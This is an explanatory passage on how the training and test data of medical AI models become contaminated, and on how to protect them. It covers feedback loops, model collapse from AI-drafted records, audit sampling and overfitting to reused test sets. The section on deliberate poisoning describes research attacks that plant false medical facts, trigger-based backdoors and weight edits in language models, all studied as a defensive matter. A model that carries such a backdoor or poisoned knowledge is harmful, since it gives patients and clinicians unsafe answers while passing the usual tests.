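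In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated what happens when a hospital retrains its model. They used data on 130,000 intensive-care patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. In the main experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and assumed that doctors used it in the next. They changed the record to survival for a chosen share of the deaths the model had correctly predicted, then retrained the model and repeated the process.

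Even when alerts prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one retraining lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 at a threshold meant to give 90% sensitivity. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked example. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the published version of the study and reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. These are relative falls, so 39% corresponds to about 17 percentage points.

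Prevented deaths probably did not cause all of this loss. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 when alerts prevented 5% of the predicted deaths and 0.41 when they prevented 50%. If prevented deaths were the only cause, preventing ten times as many should probably have lowered specificity by more than a further 0.07. The simulation also changed 1% of the correctly predicted survivals into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score, and this may account for part of the fall.

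Contamination can also affect models developed later. In a second experiment with the Mount Sinai data, Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used one model to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and later developed another to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the mortality model's training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When the kidney alerts prevented half of the correctly predicted injuries, 185 of those 404 patients survived instead, and the mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. This model tended to overestimate risk, so a team cannot assume that contamination always lowers risk estimates.

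Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted patient deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts, asked clinicians about them and reviewed the charts. Clinicians had expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in another 30 and disagreed in 34. The researchers concluded that an effective intervention rate of about 10% best matched what they saw. When they simulated retraining at about that rate, each update lowered AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over repeated updates.

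That effect is much smaller than the one Vaid and colleagues found at half the rate. The Toronto figure is probably the better guide to an ordinary ward, because it is based on real alerts. But researchers can only judge whether an alert prevented a deterioration, since nobody can observe the same patient without the alert. A model with more effective alerts would also contaminate its data faster.

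A patient saved by an alert looks the same in the chart as one who was never in danger, because both had worrying results and a good outcome. Nobody can tell them apart later unless the hospital has stored the alert and the staff's response. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, an account of the study, Vaid recommends tracking such patients.

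### False alarms that come true

An alert can also cause the outcome it predicts. Adam and colleagues give the example of an intensive-care patient whom a model wrongly expects to die. Doctors who trust the prediction may switch from curative to palliative care, and the patient then dies. The death makes the prediction look correct in the chart, and a model retrained on that chart will predict death for more similar patients.

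They simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays from Boston, about 10% of which ended in death. They assumed that clinicians always believed the model, so every false prediction of death became a recorded death. In one experiment the model began with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it wrongly predicted death for one survivor in five. After each update they chose a new threshold to bring the rate back to 20%. The rate on clean test data still kept climbing, because the records they used to choose the threshold also contained false deaths. AUROC stayed stable throughout because the model's ranking of patients hardly changed.

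The usual advice to update models also failed under the feedback loop. A model that the researchers updated every year did much better than one trained on the earliest records and never updated when the labels were clean, but it did worse with the loop. Retraining on only the past year's records was among the worst choices with the loop, although it had been the best way to recover in the earlier study of the 2008 system change. A team that uses a short training window to cope with coding changes therefore becomes more vulnerable to feedback.

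Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case because doctors do not follow every prediction and many patients survive a wrong one. When the simulated clinicians relied on their own judgement part of the time, the false positive rate rose more slowly.

This kind of feedback makes a model look better than it is. After the model goes into use, it seems to predict a larger share of deaths correctly, because some of those deaths are its own false alarms. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, warn that performance on the recorded labels can seem stable or improved while the model gets worse. A silent trial cannot reveal the problem, because its predictions do not affect care. Prevented outcomes have the opposite effect, making a useful model look worse. If both happen in the same hospital, the errors could partly cancel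 out and leave the figures looking normal.

### Records written by AI

Large language models now draft clinical notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. If a draft radiology report omits a small fracture and the doctor signs it, software that later extracts labels from the report will probably mark the patient as having no fracture.

Artsi and colleagues describe a test of discharge summaries that language models drafted for 100 emergency-department visits. Of GPT-4's summaries, only 33% were free of errors, 42% contained invented details, such as a follow-up appointment that nobody had arranged, and 47% left out something clinically relevant. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models probably do better. Doctors are also supposed to correct the drafts before signing them, so the error rate in finished records depends on how carefully they read.

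It is harder to establish how much AI-written text real records contain. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, report that 31.5% of US hospitals had deployed generative AI in clinical work. A hospital where software drafts one note in a thousand counts the same in that figure as one where it drafts half.

The long-term worry is model collapse, the decline of generative models over successive rounds of training on AI-generated data. Rare things disappear first because a limited sample can miss them by chance. Suppose a finding appears in one of every 1,000 real reports and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it generates 1,000 reports, the chance that none mentions the finding is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a new model trained only on those reports is unlikely to produce the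 finding, so it may never return. In practice the loss can be faster, because developers often set language models to favour likely wording. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that this removes rare cases from the generated text that becomes the next training set.

He and colleagues tested this on medical text. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on real clinical notes and used it to generate synthetic ones. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 only on the synthetic notes, and repeated the process until they had four generations of synthetic text. Because each generation started from a fresh copy, any decline had to come from the data rather than from prolonged training. The 790 real notes contained 656 distinct medical terms, while the four synthetic generations contained 464, 379, 303 and 222. In a parallel experiment with radiology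 reports, mentions of masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports by the fourth generation.

They also trained a system, R2GenGPT, to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. Every generation was trained on the same real images, but each later one learned from reports that its predecessor had written. The real images did not prevent the reports from deteriorating. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% at the start to 0.9% by the fourth generation. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite confirmed disease, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

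The exact figures deserve some caution, partly because the paper gives conflicting results for pneumothorax (collapsed lung). In one place the detection rate falls from 82% to 30%, and in another the system reports a collapsed lung in 95% of all images while also labelling 95% of them normal. The models were also weak to begin with. Two physicians who corrected discharge summaries from the experiment had to change 57% of the text even for the model trained on real summaries, and about 88% by the third and fourth generations.

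Training only on synthetic output is a worst case. Doctors still write and correct many notes, and a developer can keep older human-written records in the training set. He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination in real hospitals may be more gradual. They also trained models on mixtures of real and synthetic radiology reports and measured their perplexity on real reports. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts the text better. Perplexity reached 211.5 in the fourth generation when all the training data were synthetic, compared with 8.19 with 25% real data and 6.21 with 75%.

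Adding real data did not fix every problem. With 25% real reports, the vocabulary of the generated text shrank to 43 words, fewer than the 62 words with no real reports. Generating more synthetic reports did not help either, and raised perplexity on real text to 346.6. He and colleagues suggest that at least half to three-quarters of the data may need to be real, but they do not expect one threshold to suit every use.

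*Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) defines model autophagy (literally "self-eating") as the loss of diagnostic accuracy when medical AI systems repeatedly train on unverified AI-generated records. In Shih's thought experiment, a report on a cancer scan gives the correct measurement for a suspicious spot but describes it as normal activity. A busy doctor might accept the conclusion because the number is right. Shih says that nobody has yet observed such a chain of events at scale. The evidence so far consists of laboratory experiments and a plausible mechanism.

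The early signs would be that reports become more alike and mention rare diagnoses less often, even though those diagnoses are no less common among patients. Counting distinct words is an unreliable test. When He and colleagues repeated their experiment on glaucoma notes with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words, many of them irrelevant, while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma declined by 78.5%. A contaminated test set would also hide the damage. In the radiology experiment, the model trained on synthetic reports had a perplexity of 211.5 on real reports but 1.08 on its own output, so it would look nearly perfect to a team that tested it on AI-written reports.

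### Deliberate poisoning

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering by someone who wants the model to fail. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish attacks that reduce accuracy in general from attacks that cause errors only in chosen cases or when a hidden trigger is present. The checks in the AEGIS sepsis experiment caught a corrupted batch that resembled a crude attack of the first kind.

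A targeted attack can leave the overall results almost unchanged. For example, a test set might have 400 sepsis cases, eight of them in patients with a particular rare condition. If tampering makes the model miss all eight, its overall sensitivity falls by at most two percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

In the best-known medical study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in a large public collection of training text and trained language models on the result. Replacing one in every 100,000 training tokens (words or word fragments) made the models more likely to give harmful medical answers. The poisoned models scored as well on standard tests of medical knowledge as models trained on the clean text, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

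The 0.001% figure does not carry over to a typical hospital model. Developers of general language models collect huge amounts of text from the web, where almost anyone can publish. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team ran the study, attributes the problem to this reliance on unverified data, according to NYU Langone. A sepsis model learns from a hospital's own patients. The largest AEGIS training set before the corrupted batch had 16,268 records, and 0.001% of that is less than one record. To poison such a model, an attacker would need access to the hospital's records, the labelling process or a partner that contributes data.

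Hospitals that build on someone else's language model inherit whatever went into it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study on breast cancer, notes that clinical researchers often share pretrained models and adapt them to new tasks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* warns that fine-tuning, the later round of training, is also open to manipulation. An attacker may not need access to the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical facts by directly altering about 1% of a model's weights, and its general performance stayed the same. Even careful checks of a hospital's own records would not detect a poisoned pretrained model or altered weights.

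In all of these studies, the researchers acted as the attackers. The results show that tampering can work and that common tests can miss it, but not how often anyone tries it. As Han and colleagues mention, a drug company might want a model to recommend its product. A hospital's risk depends largely on how many people outside the team can add or change training records, and on whether anyone would notice.

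Lost measurement units, new codes and alerts that change treatment all arise from routine work. For a model trained on one hospital's own records, they are probably a more common source of contamination than tampering. The record alone may not be enough to tell tampering from error, because a deliberately changed label can look exactly like a clerical mistake.

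## Protecting reference data and checking new records before training

To protect reference data, a team needs to know where each record came from, who could change it and whether anyone has. The team has to collect this information from the start, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. Protection therefore begins with storage and continues with checks on every new batch.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) gives the most detailed official advice on planned updates. The FDA also issued a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), that covers the whole life of a device. Neither document is binding. Lenz and Baumhardt point out in *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox* (2025) that the FDA expects controls even on data from early experiments, before a company knows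 whether it will develop a product, because those data may still shape the finished model.

### Separating training data from test data

Besides training and test data, developers use tuning data to choose a model's settings. The FDA defines sequestration as the manufacturer having no access to the test data to develop the device. The agency asks manufacturers how they will protect the test data from the start of collection and keep them separate during each retraining.

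The team should split the data by patient rather than by record. If a woman has ten scans and eight go into training, the model may do well on the other two because it has learned her particular anatomy. The team should look for duplicate registrations, assign each patient to one set on first appearance, and keep that assignment permanently, even if the patient returns years later.

Separating test data from development data by site gives stronger protection. The FDA draft describes models that learn features of a particular scanner or clinic instead of the disease, for example when all the diseased patients were imaged on the same instrument. Such a model would still score well on a test set from the same clinic. The draft therefore recommends that test data generally come from sites that did not supply development data. A hospital that updates a model on its own patients needs a test set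 of held-out local patients as well as an outside set, because results from elsewhere cannot show whether the model works locally.

Access rules enforce the separation. The people who train the model can submit a candidate and receive summary results without opening any test records, although enough repeated requests will still reveal some information about the test data. Different people should add records, label them, train models and approve releases, and the system should log every change. The FDA asks what controls would prevent or identify malicious additions or deletions, including repeated copies that make a model overtrain on the same data.

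### Dated versions and hashes

A team should save each change to a dataset as a new dated version, never overwrite an old one, and record which version each model was trained on. If someone discovers in June that a batch from March had wrong labels, the team can then identify the affected models and go back to the February data.

Cryptographic hashes reveal whether anyone has altered a stored version. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character string, called a hash. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The team computes a hash for every record when it stores the dataset, and another for the complete list of hashes. Before each training run, it recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. An edited record no longer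 matches its hash, and an added or missing record changes the hash of the list.

Checking data against its original hashes works only if anyone who can edit the data can't also change those hashes. Otherwise an intruder could change a label, compute a new hash and replace the old one. The check also flags harmless changes, since even saving the same values in another file format alters the hash.

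A hash cannot show that a record was right when the team stored it. If a radiologist missed a fracture and the team stored the label "no fracture", the hash will match as long as the error remains. It will also match if someone tampered with the hospital's record system before the data reached the team.

### Recording where each item came from

Clinical trials already have a standard for traceable records, ALCOA+. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* as requiring data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, as well as complete, consistent, enduring and available. They note that the standard includes nothing specific to AI. A continually learning model needs some additional facts about each record, and the ways contamination arises suggest which ones.

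| Stored with each record | Use when something goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Hospital, machine and software version | Find every image taken after a particular update |
| Original value and unit | Undo a faulty conversion |
| Who or what assigned the label, when, and under which definition | Find every label from a faulty text extractor or an old definition of sepsis |
| Whether staff saw a model's alert, and what they did | Identify outcomes that treatment may have changed |
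| Whether AI drafted any of the text, and which system | Limit the share of AI-written text in training |
| Who added or edited the record, and when | Narrow the search after suspected tampering |

The entry about AI needs to allow "yes", "no" and "unknown". Many older systems did not record who or what drafted a note, and treating a blank as "no" would hide the AI-drafted text the team is looking for. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they generated any synthetic data and why the data suit their purpose. But it defines synthetic data as artificial data without real information about individuals, so an AI-drafted note about a real patient probably falls outside the definition. A team has to track such notes on its own initiative.

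### Holding new records in quarantine

New records should first go to a holding area that the training software cannot read. There the team checks units, ranges, duplicates, labels and origin, roughly in that order, because a wrong unit can make the later checks meaningless.

Comparing returning patients' new weights with their old ones can reveal a change of units. If a man's recorded weight was 70 at his last visit and 154 at this one, the new figure is probably in pounds, since 70 kilograms is 154 pounds. One such jump could be a typing error, but if many patients from the same clinic have new weights about 2.2 times their old ones, the clinic has changed its unit.

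Range checks need two sets of limits, one for impossible values and one for extreme but possible values. A body temperature of 370°C is impossible, and the team can correct it to 37.0°C if the source record confirms the missing decimal point. A potassium level of 9 mmol/L may come from a damaged blood sample or from a patient close to cardiac arrest, so a clinician should review it before the team decides whether to discard it.

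Duplicate checks should compare each batch with the test patients as well as the training patients. Someone outside the training group has to run the comparison with the test patients, or the test data would no longer be sequestered.

For labels that depend on judgement, the FDA draft recommends that annotators work independently, without knowing one another's decisions. When a condition is rare, raw agreement can make their labels look more consistent than they are. Suppose two radiologists each mark 50 of 1,000 scans as abnormal and agree on 940 (94%). If each had picked 50 at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the readers achieved: (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37, where 1 would be perfect. Of the 80 scans that at least one radiologist marked as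 abnormal, both marked only 20. A third reader should settle the other 60 before they enter training.

Checking the origin of data matters most when it comes from outside the hospital. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered real datasets on topics such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, then placed the copies where AI agents doing research with public datasets could find them. The agents noticed the manipulation in only 6% of 450 runs.

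In another experiment, the researchers had the agents audit each dataset before using it. The agents looked for papers that cited it, checked for signs that other people had used it, searched for statistical anomalies, compared it with related datasets and considered whether someone might have poisoned it. Detection rose to 77%, and every poisoned conclusion came with some warning, but the agents still used the altered data in 40% of runs. The best clues were disagreement with related datasets and simple oddities such as impossible values. A hospital can look for the same clues by comparing a partner's batch with its own records. But this experiment did not involve medical data, and an attacker who expected the audit could make the altered values look more consistent.

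### Finding likely label errors

Having two readers label every record is expensive, so teams use software to choose which labels to check. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes one widely available method, which flags records whose label contradicts a model's confident prediction, using a separate confidence threshold for each label.

In the AUROC example, patients A to D have the condition and E to J do not. Suppose a clerk has recorded A as healthy.

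First, the team gets a prediction for each patient from a model that was not trained on that patient's label. The team can divide the records into five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until every record has a prediction. To keep the example simple, the predicted risks here are the same as before.

Second, the team calculates a threshold for each label, which is the average predicted probability of that label among the records that carry it. The threshold for "condition" is the average for B, C and D, which is (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.53. The threshold for "no condition" is 0.66, the average for the other seven records, including the mislabelled A.

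Third, the team compares each patient's two probabilities with the two thresholds. If only one probability reaches its threshold, the method takes that probability's label as the patient's likely true label. If both do, it takes the label with the higher probability. If neither does, it does not count the patient.

| Patient | Recorded label | Probability of condition | Probability of no condition | Result |
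|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no condition | 0.90 | 0.10 | suspected error |
| B | condition | 0.70 | 0.30 | label fits |
| C | condition | 0.60 | 0.40 | label fits |
| D | condition | 0.30 | 0.70 | suspected error |
| E | no condition | 0.50 | 0.50 | uncounted |
| F | no condition | 0.40 | 0.60 | uncounted |
| G, H | no condition | 0.20 | 0.80 | label fits |
| I, J | no condition | 0.10 | 0.90 | label fits |

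Finally, the team estimates how many labels are wrong by scaling the counts up to the number of records with each label. One of the three "condition" records is suspect. One of the five "no condition" records counted is suspect, which scales up to 1.4 of seven. The estimate is therefore 2.4 wrong labels, although only one label is actually wrong. Such a large overestimate is not surprising with ten records, and a real dataset would have thousands.

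The method found the clerk's mistake, but it also flagged D, an atypical patient who does have the condition. Northcutt and colleagues' procedure removes suspected errors before the final training, so it would delete D's record. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) instead treats flagged records as candidates for human review, which is safer in medicine.

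The method can also miss an error. Suppose A's label is correct and the chart wrongly lists D as healthy, as in the earlier example where one wrong label raised AUROC to 1. The thresholds become 0.73 and 0.74, neither of D's probabilities reaches its threshold, and the method flags nobody.

Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the individual record. This fits a clerk who sometimes clicks the wrong box, but not missed diagnoses, which are more common in patients with unusual symptoms. Their method also does not flag labels that changed because an alert led to early treatment, since those labels are accurate. It has found errors in large collections of photographs and in a set of handwritten digits presumed to be error-free, but those results do not establish how well it works on hospital records.

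### Finding poisoned records

A poisoned record may have a plausible label and a nearly normal image. In a trigger attack, someone adds a small mark to the corner of some X-rays and labels them all healthy. The model learns to associate the mark with health and later classifies any X-ray that carries it as healthy. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, cite such attacks that succeeded nearly 98% of the time after altering as little as 0.1% of a dataset. They also explain that monitoring for drift is a poor defence because many poisoned models perform normally in validation, where no image carries the mark.

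Esfandiari and colleagues' method, the Conformal Separability Test, starts from a data source that was clean at some point. In such a source, the order of the records carries no information, a property called exchangeability. They prove that effective poisoning must leave a detectable statistical relation between the clean and poisoned data.

A simpler check based on exchangeability shows the reasoning:

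1. The team sets aside 999 records that it trusts and that the scoring model has not used.
2. It gives every trusted and new record a strangeness score, such as its distance from the most similar training records with the same label.
3. For each new record, it counts the trusted records that are at least as strange, adds one and divides by 1,000. If four trusted records are at least as strange, the result is 0.005.
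4. In a batch of 1,000 new records from the same source, about five should score 0.005 or less. If 40 do, someone should examine those 40.

This simple version would miss a small attack. An attack on 0.1% of the batch alters only one record, so the count might rise from five to six, which could easily happen by chance. The check would also raise a false alarm after a scanner upgrade, because the new images would differ from the trusted ones. And if the trusted records already contain the trigger, later poisoned records will look normal.

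Esfandiari and colleagues' test is crude, but its error rates were close to those of the best existing method on a collection of road signs and slightly lower on a collection of small photographs. Neither collection contained medical data, and their mathematical guarantee is only that detection will be better than guessing. They also mention an attack that adds only genuine, correctly labelled records, chosen to create a misleading pattern. Each of those records would pass a check for false labels, so the best clue may be that one source has suddenly contributed many similar patients.

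### Checking medical claims against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues developed a filter for language models alongside their poisoning experiment. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". The filter extracts medical claims from a model's answer, puts each into the same form and looks for a match in the graph. It flags the answer if any claim has no match.

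According to Artsi and colleagues, the filter's recall, the share of harmful answers it caught, was 91.9%. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%. Together these figures imply that about one in five flagged answers was a false alarm.

The filter checks a model's output after training, so it does not protect the training records. A team could check text the same way before training, but this would catch only false general claims. No graph can show that "no fracture" is wrong in a particular patient's report. A correct but recent discovery would also have no match until someone updated the graph. The graph could contain falsehoods too, because developers build many such graphs from published papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate whether an attacker could exploit this with AI-written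 text.

### How many records to audit

Every automatic method misses some errors, so people also need to read a random sample of records. If a share p of the records is bad, each sampled record has a 1 − p chance of being sound. The chance that all n records in the sample are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of bad records | Chance of at least one in 100 | Records needed for a 95% chance |
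|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

A reader needs to check about 3/p randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, where p is the fraction of records that are bad. At five minutes a record, this takes about 25 hours if 1% of the records are bad and 250 hours if 0.1% are. These figures assume the reader recognises every bad record. A reader who spots only half of them needs to read about twice as many.

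An audit that finds no errors therefore doesn't rule out a small number of bad records. If 300 random records contain no errors, the team can be reasonably confident that fewer than about 1% of all records are bad. In the largest clean AEGIS training set, with 16,268 records, 1% would be about 160. If an attacker altered 0.1%, or about 16 records, an audit of 300 would have a 26% chance of including any of them.

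Targeted checks can find far more with the same effort. Suppose a batch of 10,000 records contains ten poisoned ones, all from a partner clinic that supplied 200. The rate is 0.1% across the batch but 5% within the clinic's share, so reading 59 of the clinic's records gives about the same chance of finding a poisoned one as reading 3,000 chosen at random from the whole batch. The stored facts about origin let the team sample separately from each new site, labeller or software version. The team can also read the records that confident learning flagged and all the positive labels for rare conditions.

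Targeted checks find only the problems that someone thought to look for, so a smaller random audit should continue alongside them. The random audit also provides an estimate of the overall error rate, which targeted samples alone cannot provide because the team chose them for being suspicious.

The same caution applies to correcting a test set, because rereading only the cases where the model and the label disagree can overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose a model disagrees with 100 of 1,000 test labels, so its measured accuracy is 90%. The team rereads those 100 cases, finds that 20 labels were wrong and raises the accuracy to 92%. But if the model also agreed with 20 wrong labels among the 900 cases that nobody reread, its true accuracy is still 90%. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the cases where the model and the label agree, and they should not see the model's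 answers in either group.

### What strict filtering removes

Rare diseases produce unusual records, so a filter that removes unusual records can remove patients with those diseases. In a dataset of 10,000 patients, 20 might have a rare disease. A filter that discards the most unusual 1% removes 100 records. If ten of those belong to patients with the disease, the model loses half of its examples of it. Tian and colleagues note that rare diseases and minority groups are already scarce in medical datasets, and they recognise that quality control can itself introduce selection bias.

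The team won't see the loss if it applies the same filter to the test set. The FDA draft accepts that developers may clean training data by removing incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records, but test data should receive only the processing that real data will receive when the device is in use. If the device will read blurred scans, the test set should include them. BEACON's test missed the problem with outdated lactate values because of an exclusion of this kind.

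The FDA asks manufacturers for their exclusion criteria and for ways to limit the effect of exclusions on training and testing. To do this, a team can compare the rejected records with the accepted ones by diagnosis, age, sex, ethnicity and hospital. If a filter rejects 1% of all patients but 50% of those with one disease, a clinician should read the rejected records of patients with that disease before anyone discards them. Correcting a wrong unit or label is better than deleting the patient's record. The team should keep rejected records in quarantine in case the filter is wrong.

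### Keeping old records and deleting them

Old records help prevent catastrophic forgetting, and a team needs them to investigate past errors, but they also contain private information about patients. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep identifiable data only for as long as their purpose requires. It also lets people demand deletion in some circumstances, with exceptions that include legal obligations and some scientific research.

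Device rules can require manufacturers to keep data they would otherwise delete. The FDA guidance cites a US rule that manufacturers keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release. The agency also asks whether they will remove obsolete data and by what criteria. Before collecting data, a team should determine whether each kind of record must be kept or removed.

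Removing patients' identities reduces the privacy risk but makes the data harder to protect. Without any link to the patient, the team cannot recognise a returning patient, correct a label from the chart or find the record of someone who asks for deletion. A common compromise is to replace names with codes and leave the key with the hospital. Coded records still count as personal data under the GDPR, so its duties still apply to them.

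Deletion also conflicts with keeping every version unchanged, because a patient's record may be in dozens of versions and backups. One solution is to encrypt each patient's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the record must be deleted. The stored files and their hashes stay the same, but nobody can read that patient's data. Whether this satisfies a legal duty to erase depends on the law that applies.

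Even after a hospital deletes a patient's record completely, a model trained on that record keeps what it learned until the team retrains it without that patient. Deletions can also change test results. Suppose a model detected 80 of the 100 sepsis cases in the test set, and the hospital then deletes ten of those patients, including four the model had detected. Its sensitivity rises from 80% to 84% (76 of 90). The model has not improved, so the team has to run the earlier versions on the remaining patients before comparing them with a new one.

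## Testing many updates on the same held-out patients

A test set can lose its value even if nobody changes its records. When a team tests many updates on the same patients, it uses the scores to decide which changes to keep. Some changes raise the score only because they happen to suit those patients, so the model gradually comes to fit them better than it fits anyone else. This can happen even if the developers see only the scores and never the records.

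Testing each update on new patients would avoid the problem, but it is expensive. Innolitics, a consultancy for medical software companies, puts the cost of a replacement test set at $100,000 to $500,000 for many AI teams. Collecting more cases may also be unethical, as Alexej Gossmann of the FDA pointed out in Diagnostics World News (2019). It could require, for example, a biopsy that a patient does not otherwise need.

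### The best of 20 updates

Suppose a test set has 500 patients and a model's true accuracy among all such patients is 80%. The model's measured accuracy will differ from 80% by chance. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

A team might build 20 updates that all have a true accuracy of 80%, test them on the same 500 patients and release the one with the highest score. If their chance errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the chosen update appears about 3.3 points more accurate than it is. The team would report an accuracy of about 83% and an improvement that does not exist. The average inflation would be 2.1 points with five updates and 4.5 with 100. A larger test set reduces this inflation. With 4,067 patients, the number in the AEGIS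 experiment, it would be only 1.2 points for the best of 20.

Real updates usually inflate the result less, because successive versions of a model learn from mostly the same records and make mostly the same mistakes. If two updates with 80% accuracy made independent errors, one would be right and the other wrong for about 160 of the 500 patients. Two versions of the same model might differ in this way for only 16. The inflation is proportional to the square root of this number, so it would fall from 3.3 points to about 1.1.

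This is because a shared error shifts all the scores together. If the 500 patients happen to be easy to diagnose, all 20 updates score too high, but choosing the highest score doesn't add to that error. Only errors that differ between updates can lead to the wrong choice.

### When each result guides the next update

The inflation can be much larger when developers use the test results to build the model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used half the records for training and half for testing.

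A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training half, kept those with a similar correlation in the test half, and combined them into a model. When the analyst started from the 500 most promising variables, the model was over 63% accurate on both halves but no better than guessing on fresh data.

Developers often detect overfitting, when a model learns chance patterns, by looking for a gap between training and test results. There was no gap here because the model had overfitted both halves of the data.

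### How Thresholdout limits what developers learn

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a method called Thresholdout. Developers can use the training data freely, but they get results from the test set only through software that works as follows:

1. The team sets a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget, which is the number of times the software may release a result from the test patients.
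2. A developer submits an update. The software calculates its accuracy on the training patients and on the test patients.
3. The software compares the gap between the two results with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold. If the gap is smaller, it reports the training result.
4. If the gap is larger, it reports the test result with random noise added and reduces the budget by one.
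5. When the budget reaches zero, the software stops reporting results, and the team needs new test patients.

This invented example has a threshold of 4 points and a budget of two. The developer sees only the reported accuracy.

| Update | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Noisy threshold | Reported accuracy | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 80% | 2 | 4.3 | 82% | 2 |
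| 2 | 91% | 81% | 10 | 3.6 | 80.2% | 1 |
| 3 | 84% | 81% | 3 | 4.9 | 84% | 1 |
| 4 | 93% | 80% | 13 | 4.1 | 81.1% | 0 |

For updates 1 and 3, the developer learns only that the training and test results roughly agree. The reported figure can therefore be wrong by about as much as the threshold, as it is for update 3.

The noise prevents developers from working out the exact test results by making many tiny changes to a model. It comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data. With the noise, replacing any one patient hardly changes the probability of any answer, so a model built using those answers cannot depend much on particular patients.

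In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the analyst from overfitting the test half, and the accuracy it reported was within about 4 points of the true accuracy. The test half contained 10,000 records, many more than most hospitals could label to a high standard.

Many neural networks fit their training records almost perfectly, so every update to one would show a large gap between its training and held-out results and use up some of the budget. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that the first estimate doesn't have to come from the training set. A team could instead use the result on its tuning data, which is usually more accurate. The paper also describes a one-sided version that uses the budget only when the first estimate looks too good.

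Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues (2021), in *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms*, studied the problem for AUROC, the most common measure in medical studies. They repeatedly modified and retrained five types of machine-learning algorithm and tested every version on the same fairly small test set. With ordinary reuse, the measured AUROC rose well above the true value over successive rounds. Thresholdout reduced this bias but made the reported values less certain. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises these results.

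### Releasing only approval or rejection

A team can release even less information by telling developers only whether an update has passed. But Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, showed that developers can overfit a test set from these answers alone. They simulated a test set of 100 patients and started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer proposed 50 changes, and whenever one was approved, it went further in the same direction. Each update had to pass an ordinary statistical test with a 10% risk of a wrong approval.

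In 75% of the runs, the developer got approval for at least one inferior update. By the end, the approvals implied that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

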